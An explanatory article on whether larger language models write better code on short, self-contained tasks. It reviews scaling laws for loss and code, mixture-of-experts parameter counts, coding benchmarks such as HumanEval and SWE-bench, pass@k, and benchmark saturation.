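# Do larger language models always write better code on short, self-contained tasks? What the evidence says about scaling laws

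## What is being compared: model size, short coding tasks and scaling laws

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Such models now write a great deal of computer code. Developers usually offer their models in several sizes. The larger ones cost more to train and run, and many people assume that they also do better work. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) call this a "common belief" in *The Larger the Better?*.

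The belief that larger language models write better code is only partly right for short, self-contained tasks. A task is self-contained when its description includes everything needed to solve it and the answer is one function or one small program. Among models that one developer trained on similar data with similar methods, the larger one usually solves more of these tasks. Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different developers or different years. A small model trained on more data, or better-suited data, often matches one many times its size. The usual tests are often too easy to show a difference between the two, and several attempts by a cheap model can make up for a single attempt by an expensive one. Size matters more when a task takes many steps or is part of a large codebase. These findings don't refute the scaling laws, the formulas researchers use to predict how models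 improve with size and data, because those formulas don't predict how many tests a program passes.

### Two readings of "larger is better"

The claim that larger models always write better code can mean that adding parameters makes a model better at coding when everything else is equal. Testing this causal claim requires a set of models that differ in size and little else. The claim can also mean that, of any two models on the market, the one with more parameters writes better code. That would be a rule for choosing between models, and one pair in which the smaller model writes better code is enough to disprove it.

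Results from 2021 showed that larger models did better within one family, but that a larger model could do worse than a smaller one from another family. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models with extra training on Python code from GitHub, the code-hosting site. On 164 short Python problems, the Codex model with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8% at the first attempt, and the one with 300 million solved 13.2%. GPT-J, an outside model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%, slightly less than the Codex model one twentieth its size. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training on code solved none. The difference came largely from the training data. Codex had trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files, while GPT-J had trained on a general collection that was 8% GitHub code.

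In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found the same steady gain within one model family. They tested models from 244 million to 137 billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same number of percentage points.

### What "larger" measures

A parameter, or weight, is a number that training sets and that the model then uses to compute each next token. Unless otherwise stated, model size means the total number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out from its count the parameters that only represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, because the trends are cleaner without them. It also gives a rule of thumb that running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per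 parameter for each token and training it takes about six.

For some years developers increased the number of parameters but barely changed the amount of training text, which they count in tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) list GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, Gopher and Chinchilla each took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations to train. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, despite having a quarter as many parameters. Either model could reasonably be called "larger", depending on whether one counts parameters or training text.

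A third complication is the way many current models are built. A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one block in a layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a gating function that sends each token to only a few of them (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters.

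Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, has 47 billion parameters in total but only about 13 billion active ones, because its gate picks two of eight experts in each layer. If s is the number of shared parameters and e is the number in one expert across all layers, both in billions, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13. This gives about 5.7 billion parameters for each expert and 1.7 billion for the shared parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Mixtral does as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but still needs memory for all 47 billion parameters, since any expert may be needed next.

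The gap between total and active parameters is much wider in newer models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 5%, are active for each token. Holding the whole model in memory takes two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each.

Which of two models is larger can therefore depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* compares a dense model of 27 billion parameters with an earlier mixture-of-experts model from the same developer, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active. The newer model is about fifteen times smaller by total parameters but about 1.6 times as large by active parameters. At two operations per active parameter, it does about 54 billion operations for each token,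 compared with 34 billion for the older model. Anyone reporting that the smaller model did better should say whether they mean smaller by total or active parameters.

### From one function to a whole codebase

Here is a complete task in the style of HumanEval, the set of 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex:

```python
def longest_run(s: str) -> int:
    """Return the length of the longest run of one
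    repeated character in s. Return 0 if s is empty."""
    best = run = 0
    previous = None
    for ch in s:
        run = run + 1 if ch == previous else 1
        best = max(best, run)
        previous = ch
    return best

assert longest_run("aabbbc") == 3
assert longest_run("") == 0
```

The model receives the first line and the description in triple quotation marks, and must write the rest of the function. The two lines at the bottom are tests that the examiner runs afterwards. The answer counts as correct only if every test passes. A program that takes the maximum over all runs without first checking for an empty string would pass the first test but crash on the second, so it would be marked incorrect.

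Researchers compare models on large collections of such tasks, called benchmarks. The four most relevant here differ considerably in how much work and context their tasks require.

HumanEval's problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published exercises. The problems vary widely in difficulty. On three sample problems, the largest Codex model's chance of passing in a single attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

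Austin and colleagues built MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a benchmark of 974 Python tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve. Each task has a description, typically one sentence long, and three tests. The median reference solution is five lines long. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes the tests in the prompt along with the description.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the programming contests of LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The May 2024 version has 511 problems, with about 17 tests each. These problems are harder because the solver has to find an algorithm, but each problem statement still contains all the information needed. Every problem has a release date, so testers can leave out those that might have been in a model's training data.

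*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests a different kind of task, using 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The model gets a report or request and the entire codebase, which averages about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, and must change the code so that the project's own tests pass. The reference fixes average only 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. Much of the work is finding which lines to change and not breaking anything else. Many scores now come from SWE-bench Verified, a version that OpenAI made with the benchmark's creators because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or overly specific tests (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024).

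The Qwen models' scores on two of these benchmarks illustrate both readings of "larger is better". The scores are the developer's own, taken from Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit*, which reposts the model's documentation.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 83.6 | 76.2 |
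| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 83.9 | 77.2 |

Within the Qwen3.5 generation, the model with more total parameters scores higher on both tests. A 27-billion-parameter model from the next generation roughly matches it on LiveCodeBench, with a difference of 0.3 points, and scores one point higher on SWE-bench Verified. Newer training can therefore improve a small model on repository tasks too, so short tasks and repository tasks do not divide neatly. The comparison within Qwen3.5 is also imperfect, because one model is dense and the other is a mixture of experts.

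### Counting successes: pass@k

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same description yields different programs on different attempts. Scores therefore have to be reported with the number of attempts the model had. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests, so pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt.

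Generating exactly k programs per problem and checking whether any of them works would give a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is thus the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one.

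Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 3 of them pass, and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those selections contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, while pass@1 is 0.3. Chen and colleagues show that treating 0.3 as the true chance of success and computing 1 − 0.7^5, which gives 0.83 here, underestimates pass@5 on average.

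The choice of k strongly affects scores. The 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. A fair test of size alone holds k fixed. Hassid and colleagues found that, with k fixed, the larger models in the Code Llama family (7 to 70 billion parameters) generally score higher. Fixing the computing budget instead gives the smaller model more attempts. Relying on a high k also requires tests to pick out the working program.

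### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws concern a different measure, validation loss. To obtain it, researchers keep some text out of training, let the model predict each next token of that text, and average the error. Lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts this loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Its most common form is

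L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where E, A, B, a and b are positive constants that come out of the fit. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as the training data grows.

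The idea that loss follows such regular curves goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation, as long as the other two are not limiting factors. The exponent for size was about 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. From their fits, they concluded that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer.

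Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the three-term formula above to more than 400 models and disagreed with that advice. They found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a compute budget ten times larger calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They trained Chinchilla to test this prediction. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the confidence intervals around their fitted constants, but the form of the equation is still in use. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), for example, fits it to models trained on code and also finds that loss falls as N grows with D held fixed.

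With D held fixed, then, the formula supports the first reading of "larger is better", at least for loss. It gives no support to the second. Take a small model with N1 parameters and D1 training tokens, and a large one with N2 parameters and D2 tokens. If the same constants apply to both, the small model has the lower loss whenever

A/N1^a − A/N2^a < B/D2^b − B/D1^b

that is, whenever its extra training text saves more than its missing parameters cost. A smaller model that beats a larger one in this way is something the law predicts.

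The formula also has no term for passing tests. Loss is an average over all tokens, and many tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as brackets, indentation, or a variable name that occurred one line earlier. A test checks the whole program. If a model wrote `else 0` where the function above has `else 1`, only one token would be wrong, but the function would return 2 for "aabbbc" and fail the test. Chen and colleagues measured both loss and pass rate on the Codex family. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.13, while the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of size. By their formula, going from 300 million to 12 billion parameters cuts the loss by a little under 40%. Over the same range, the pass rate slightly more than doubled, an increase that could not have been calculated from the loss formula.

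A fitted law also does not rank models from different developers. Its constants apply only to one architecture, one body of training text and one way of splitting text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues caution that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. When developers use different vocabularies, as they often do, even their models' losses per token are not directly comparable.

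## What scaling laws for code predict

Luo and colleagues trained 117 models of one architecture on public code, mostly from GitHub, to measure the tradeoff between model size and amount of training data. They measured each model's validation loss on 6.3 million tokens of private production code, after checking that none of it overlapped with the training data. They trained every model size on every amount of data, from 2 billion to 128 billion tokens. They give the sizes as 0.2 billion to 3.8 billion parameters, though their full list of runs stops at 3.18 billion.

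At every amount of training text, loss fell steadily as the models grew. So making a model larger does lower its loss on code, at least within this range. Luo and colleagues found no sign that extra size soon stops helping. They had suspected it might, because most well-known models built for code have 32 billion parameters or fewer. They think developers keep code models small because good code is scarce and autocomplete has to respond quickly.

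### The fitted law

For these runs, the three-term formula from the previous section becomes

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

with N and D as plain counts of parameters and tokens. Take a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 128 billion training tokens. Its penalty for limited size is about 0.012 and its penalty for limited text about 0.037, which makes the predicted loss 0.268. More text is the better investment here, because the text penalty is three times as large. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss by 0.0069, and doubling the parameters would lower it by only 0.0034. For a model with 200 million parameters and the same text, the order is reversed: doubling the parameters would save about 0.014, twice as much as doubling the tokens. Whether size or text helps more therefore depends on how much of each a model already has.

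Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula called Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, had developed for models of general text. The three-term law assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model and a large one. Li and colleagues tested this assumption. For each model size, they measured how far the loss fell when they increased the training text by a factor of about 1.4. The drop shrank as a power of the amount of text, as the older law predicts, but the constants of that power law changed with model size. They therefore let both constants depend on N:

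L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

Here U, B and A are smooth functions of model size. Li and colleagues fitted them to a grid of small runs and then predicted the loss of six runs outside it, including one with a 25.1-billion-parameter model. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the three-term law. On the code models the improvement was smaller, from an average error of 1.03% to 0.82%.

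The two fits disagree about the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training text. The three-term law puts it at 0.2193, while the Farseer fit puts it at about 8 × 10^-7, which is practically zero. A high floor means that making models larger will eventually stop improving them. Luo and colleagues defend the lower figure by pointing out that a model reads thousands of tokens before it predicts the next one. A stretch of code that long almost never occurs twice in a finite collection, so only one token ever follows it there. That is true of the training data, but validation loss is measured on new code, where a programmer can choose between several names for a variable. The lowest loss that Luo and colleagues report for their large test runs is 0.2538, which is above both floors, so their experiments can't show which is right.

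### Three models with the same training budget

Luo and colleagues then tested the fits on three new models. Training each one took 5.36 × 10^21 operations, roughly twice as many as the largest earlier run, but the models differed in parameter count and amount of training text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Predicted by three-term law | Predicted by Farseer |
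|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The model with 2.27 billion parameters beat one 2.8 times its size. Both had the same developer, architecture, data source and computing budget, the factors that usually confound such comparisons. The larger model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, and this turned out to be too few for code.

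The difference in loss is small, about 1.2%, but the three-term law predicts that doubling the size of a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens would reduce its loss by only slightly more. Each row is a single run, so the results don't show how much the losses would vary between repeated runs.

The smallest model shows that more text can't make up for fewer parameters indefinitely. It trained on more than four times as much code as the largest model but ended with a higher loss, although both fits had predicted a lower one. By the three-term law, a model with 1.34 billion parameters should need only about 390 billion tokens to match the 6.37-billion-parameter model, but 567 billion were not enough. Repeated data can't explain the shortfall, because the training pool held 895.5 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the predictions were less accurate at extreme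 ratios of tokens to parameters because few of the original 117 runs had such ratios.

### How much text makes up for a smaller model

The fitted law also gives a price for each missing parameter. Suppose a developer wants a model with 1.3 billion parameters to match the loss of one with 3.8 billion parameters and 128 billion training tokens. The calculation has four steps:

1. The size penalty is 534.374/(3.8 × 10^9)^0.4853 = 0.0120 for the large model and 534.374/(1.3 × 10^9)^0.4853 = 0.0202 for the small one. The small model is behind by 0.0082.
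2. The large model's text penalty is 76.0743/(128 × 10^9)^0.2983 = 0.0370.
3. To draw level, the small model needs a text penalty of 0.0370 − 0.0082 = 0.0288.
4. Solving 76.0743/D^0.2983 = 0.0288 for D gives about 296 billion tokens.

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training takes 2.9 × 10^21 operations for the large model and 2.3 × 10^21 for the small one, about 21% less. Running the small model also takes about a third as much compute per token.

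The same calculation for other sizes shows where the bargain ends. Every model in this table would have the same predicted loss, 0.268.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 128 billion | 2.9 × 10^21 |
| 2.3 billion | 175 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 1.3 billion | 296 billion | 2.3 × 10^21 |
| 0.6 billion | about 1,070 billion | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 0.2 billion | no amount is enough | – |

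A model with 600 million parameters could still catch up, but it would need more than eight times as much text as the largest model and would take more compute to train. A model with 200 million parameters could not catch up with any amount of text, because its size penalty of 0.050 plus the floor of 0.2193 already exceeds the target.

These figures extrapolate beyond the fitted range. None of the 117 runs used more than 128 billion tokens, and the largest model listed has slightly fewer than 3.8 billion parameters. If the large model has 3.18 billion parameters, the small one needs about 262 billion tokens and the saving in training compute falls to 16%. The Farseer fit gives a higher figure for the original example, around 320 billion tokens. Since both fits overestimated the performance of the smallest of the three test models, the small model in that example may well need more than 296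 billion tokens.

The calculation also assumes that all the extra text is new. Developers who run out of new code can repeat or paraphrase what they have. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the value of this reused text depends on the model's size and how much text it has already been trained on, and that the benefit levels off as developers add more. That study used models of up to 600 million parameters and a general collection of text, so its numbers may not apply to code.

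### Does code gain more from text or from size?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*. In 420 of these, they trained separate models on Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust, with 0.1 billion to 3.1 billion parameters and 2 billion to 64 billion tokens. They concluded that in all seven languages, adding text lowers the loss more than adding parameters does. This seems at first to agree with Luo and colleagues, who call code "data-hungry".

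The fitted laws behind the two statements imply different ways to divide a larger training budget between model size and text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed how to calculate the best division from the exponents. If a is the exponent for size and b the one for text, the best model size grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best amount of text in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)), where C is the training compute. When b is low, as in the situation Luo and colleagues describe, the text penalty shrinks so slowly that reducing it takes a great deal more text. Most of a larger budget should go into parameters if b is high, because the text penalty soon becomes negligible.

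The table shows what each fit implies for a developer whose computing budget has grown tenfold. The row for Yang and colleagues uses the law they fitted for a mixture of all seven languages. That law covers both writing code and translating it between languages. Hoffmann and colleagues instead found the best model size for GitHub code directly at each of four budgets.

| Source | Exponent for size | Exponent for text | Model size grows by | Training text grows by |
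|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 0.4853 | 0.2983 | 2.4 times | 4.2 times |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.2186 | 0.6859 | 5.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, GitHub code | – | – | 3.4 times | 3.0 times |

The two groups' laws conflict mainly when extended to larger budgets than those in the runs. Within the range that Yang and colleagues tested, the law of Luo and colleagues also favours adding text over enlarging the model. For a model with 3.1 billion parameters and 64 billion tokens, it predicts that doubling the text would lower the loss by about 0.0085 and doubling the model's size by 0.0038.

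The extension is more doubtful for Yang and colleagues. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, their 2025 survey, lists fitted exponents for the same seven languages, and those for text lie between 1.13 and 1.35. With the Python exponent, 1.217, ten times as much text would remove 94% of the text penalty, compared with about half under the law of Luo and colleagues. If the higher exponents held for larger amounts of text, a model would gain almost nothing from training beyond the first hundred billion tokens or so, and the 6.37-billion-parameter model in the three-way test should have won. The exponents may be high because the runs on single languages ended at 64 billion tokens, when the loss was still falling steeply, as it does early in training. The data may also have contributed, because Yang and colleagues used collections of equivalent programs in several languages,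 which are probably more uniform than GitHub as a whole.

Their comparison of languages needs similar care. They report that interpreted languages such as Python have higher exponents than compiled ones such as Rust, and so gain more from larger models and more training text. The survey repeats this claim, but in its own table Python has the lowest size exponent of the seven languages, 0.221, and Go, a compiled language, has the highest, 0.845. The two works are consistent in how they order the floors, with C# lowest and Python highest, which fits the idea that strict rules about types make code easier to predict. A law fitted to one programming language is therefore a poor guide to the loss in another.

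Researchers also disagree on whether code calls for more text than prose does. In the GitHub experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best model size grew slightly faster than the amount of text as compute increased, whereas for ordinary web text the two grew equally. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, argued that easily compressed data favours larger models over more text. Pandey trained models on six artificial languages and found that the best split moved towards more text as the languages became harder to compress. Real code compresses better than prose, so by this reasoning code models should be larger rather than trained on more text. But no run used more than 100 million tokens, and one of the fits gave a minimum loss of −1,693, which is impossible because loss can't be negative. Luo and colleagues tested the question directly, on real code and with thousands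 of times more text, so their result deserves more weight.

Even so, ratios of tokens to parameters aren't quite comparable between code and prose. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best model size grows in proportion to the number of bytes in the training text, not the number of tokens. If a token of code holds fewer bytes than a token of prose, the best ratio of tokens to parameters will be higher for code. This might explain part of the gap between 150 tokens per parameter for code and the usual 20, but probably not all of it, because the difference is more than sevenfold.

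### The best size depends on what the model should learn

Most developers train models on code alongside many other kinds of text, but Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that no single model size suits every ability. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At each budget, they varied the model size, adjusted the number of training tokens to keep total compute the same, and looked for the size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to a set of test questions. Some tests covered factual knowledge, and others, including HumanEval and MBPP, covered code.

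Roberts and colleagues compared their results with the model sizes that Meta's researchers had recommended for Llama 3 on the basis of general validation loss. Factual questions called for larger models than those, and code called for smaller models trained on more text. They saw this pattern in one group of tests and confirmed it in another that they had set aside. They suspect that the difference has to do with compression. A model needs separate room for each fact, because learning the capital of one country doesn't help it remember the capital of another, whereas a single rule of programming applies to many programs.

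This is one possible reason why small models can do comparatively well at code. A large general-purpose model may use much of its capacity for facts that a short function doesn't need. The result isn't specific to short tasks, because the code tests also included SWE-bench and other work on whole codebases. It also doesn't show that the small models could complete such work, since Roberts and colleagues measured the loss on a known solution and did not ask the models to find one.

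The best model size also depended on the training data. The original mixture was about 58% text rich in facts and 20% code. When Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, a higher share lowered the loss on code and raised the best model size for it. The scarcity of code in the original mixture thus partly explains why smaller models were better for code in the first experiment. But factual knowledge still required larger models when each skill had the same share of relevant text, so scarcity doesn't explain the whole difference. They could run this experiment only at their smallest compute budget, 6 × 10^18 operations, about a thousandth of what Luo and colleagues used for each of their three test models.

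The choice of validation text also changed the estimated best size, by nearly 50% for some mixtures at the smallest budget. The difference narrowed as budgets grew but was still more than 10% at the three largest. A recommended size therefore depends on the kind of text used for validation. Luo and colleagues' optimum is for production code, and exercises like those in HumanEval could have a somewhat different one.

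### How a smaller model can win without breaking the law

Training on more text is the clearest way for a smaller model to predict code better than a larger one, and it works at much larger scales than the experiments on code alone. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla and Gopher on code from GitHub. Chinchilla needed 0.337 bits to encode each byte of code, while Gopher, which is four times as large but was trained on far less text, needed 0.377. Chinchilla's loss was therefore about 11% lower. Measuring loss per byte makes the comparison fair even between models that split text into tokens differently.

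Better-suited text can have the same effect without any increase in quantity. The formula has no separate term for quality, but its fitted constants change with the text. Yang and colleagues trained models on two passes over the same 64 billion tokens of Java. When they replaced the second pass with 64 billion tokens of C#, a language with similar syntax, the loss on Java fell from 0.903 to 0.718, although the model size and the total number of tokens stayed the same. For Python, however, adding any of the other languages except Java made the loss slightly worse than repeating the Python text.

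The order of the training text can matter more than model size. Yang and colleagues trained one set of models on shuffled programs and another on programs placed beside their translations into other programming languages. Both sets used a trillion tokens. On a test of short Java problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on paired programs solved 15.8%, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on shuffled programs solved 14.6%. Within each set, the larger model always did better on Java. However, pairing lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's Python score from 34.2% to 26.2%.

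Luo and colleagues found a similar limit when they mixed prose into the training data and repeated all 117 runs for each of two mixtures. According to the fitted curves, a mixture with 30% prose helps very small models that have little code to learn from. Their example has 32 million parameters, well below the smallest model they trained. At 940 million parameters, pure code gave a lower loss at every ratio of code tokens to parameters, so the best mixture may depend on model size.

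Developers also have a reason to train small models for longer than is optimal under these laws. The laws leave out the compute needed to run the finished model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included the compute needed to generate several answers to each question, and the optimal models became much smaller, with far more training text per parameter. They fitted their law to models with fewer than a billion parameters, and none of their eight tests involved programming. But the reasoning applies to any heavily used model, because training happens once, while every parameter adds to the compute needed each time the model runs.

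None of these small models contradicts the scaling law, because each had more text, different text or text arranged differently. A larger model would contradict the law only if it had a higher loss than a smaller one after training on the same tokens in the same way, with settings suited to the larger model's size. In the 117 runs on code, Luo and colleagues found that larger models had a lower loss at every amount of text.

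## Why short tests often cannot tell models apart

A model can become better at predicting code without scoring higher on a coding test. It always predicts some text badly, so its validation loss can keep falling. But a model that already solves nearly all the HumanEval problems has little room to improve its score.

### From loss to pass rate

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a formula that produces an S-shaped curve like the one for the Codex models. For problems of equal difficulty it amounts to

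−log(pass rate) = α/C^k

where C is the compute used in training and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that ten times as much compute halves the left-hand side, which means a k of about 0.3. Halving the logarithm of a number gives its square root, so each tenfold increase in compute replaces the pass rate with its square root. The table applies this rule to a model that starts at 1%. The starting point and the value of k are only illustrative.

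| Compute | Pass rate | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 10% | 9 points |
| 100 | 32% | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 56% | 25 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 19 points |
| 100,000 | 87% | 12 points |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 6 points |
| 10,000,000 | 96% | 3 points |

The last tenfold increase still halves the failure rate, from about 7% to 3.5%. That could matter a lot in a task with many steps, but on HumanEval the difference is only about six problems out of 164.

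Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used the formula to predict its HumanEval results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for most of the other groups were nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

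Pass rates on short coding tasks can be predictable, at least under favourable conditions. All the models came from one developer and shared a training method. OpenAI could not estimate very low pass rates, so it restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. Even then, OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

Other attempts to predict test scores have gone less well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18, or 39%, scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. Changes in the test procedure could also alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, one group's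 models improved steadily while another group's did not. The tasks the paper discusses by name involve answering questions and completing text, so the 39% may not hold for writing code.

They also found that the choice of validation text can change which model looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code. The task was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Models with equal loss on web text scored about the same, whichever collection they had trained on. But among models with equal loss on code, those trained on C4 scored much higher. Training on code probably lowers loss on code without helping much with everyday passages.

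Loss is a better guide to ability when models share training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work in which models trained on the same data had similar abilities at equal loss, even if they differed in size or architecture. This is another reason not to compare losses between developers.

The probability that a model gives to the correct answers may be an even better guide. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that the probability of the reference solutions predicted pass rates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, more closely than training compute did. It also fitted −log(pass@k) with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, as in the scaling law for loss. These results are for maths, and code may behave differently.

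### Common skills and rare ones

One theory explains how loss can keep falling after scores on easy tests have stopped rising. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as facts or small procedures, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with many predictions and others with very few, and a model learns the most useful ones first.

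The theory leads to a scaling law in three steps:

1. Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and assume that the frequency of the skill at rank r is proportional to 1/r^(a+1), where a is a positive constant.
2. A model that has learned the first n skills does badly only where it needs one of the rest. Adding up their frequencies gives a loss above the floor that is proportional to 1/n^a.
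3. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N. The loss above the floor is then proportional to 1/N^a, which is the size term of the usual scaling law.

On this account, models tie on easy coding tests because the problems require only common skills. Suppose a small model has learned the 10,000 most frequent skills and a large one the first 20,000. With a = 0.083, a value that Michaud and colleagues measured on real models, the large model's loss above the floor would be about 6% lower. If no problem in the test requires a skill beyond rank 8,000, both models can solve everything. Only the large model could solve a problem that requires the skill at rank 15,000.

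Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network had to decide whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, with the frequencies the theory assumes. As the networks grew, they went abruptly from failing a subtask to solving it, roughly in order from most to least frequent, but the average loss fell smoothly.

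The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, an open model family, on about 10 million tokens. The loss followed a power law for the six smaller models but not for the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, so they left that model out of the fit. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. But gradual learning, without any separate skills, could produce the same pattern.

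The scaling laws for code give the theory mixed support. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for training text should be a/(a+1), where a is the exponent for model size. Luo and colleagues found a size exponent of 0.4853, which implies a text exponent of 0.327, close to the 0.2983 they fitted. For the mixture of seven programming languages, Yang and colleagues found a size exponent of 0.2186, which implies a text exponent of 0.179, but they fitted 0.6859, almost four times as much.

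Researchers also disagree about the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes separate skills but compares learning to falling dominoes, where a model starts improving at one skill as it finishes learning another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If so, a rare combination of common skills could be hard even when each skill is easy.

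*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why model size and training text depend on each other. A larger model has room for more rare skills, but it can learn them only if the text contains enough examples, and training on the same text again adds no new examples.

### Benchmarks at their ceiling

GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval in 2023, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the best scores had reached 99.4% on HumanEval and 94.2% on MBPP. The top HumanEval score is 163 problems out of 164, so a better model could solve at most one more.

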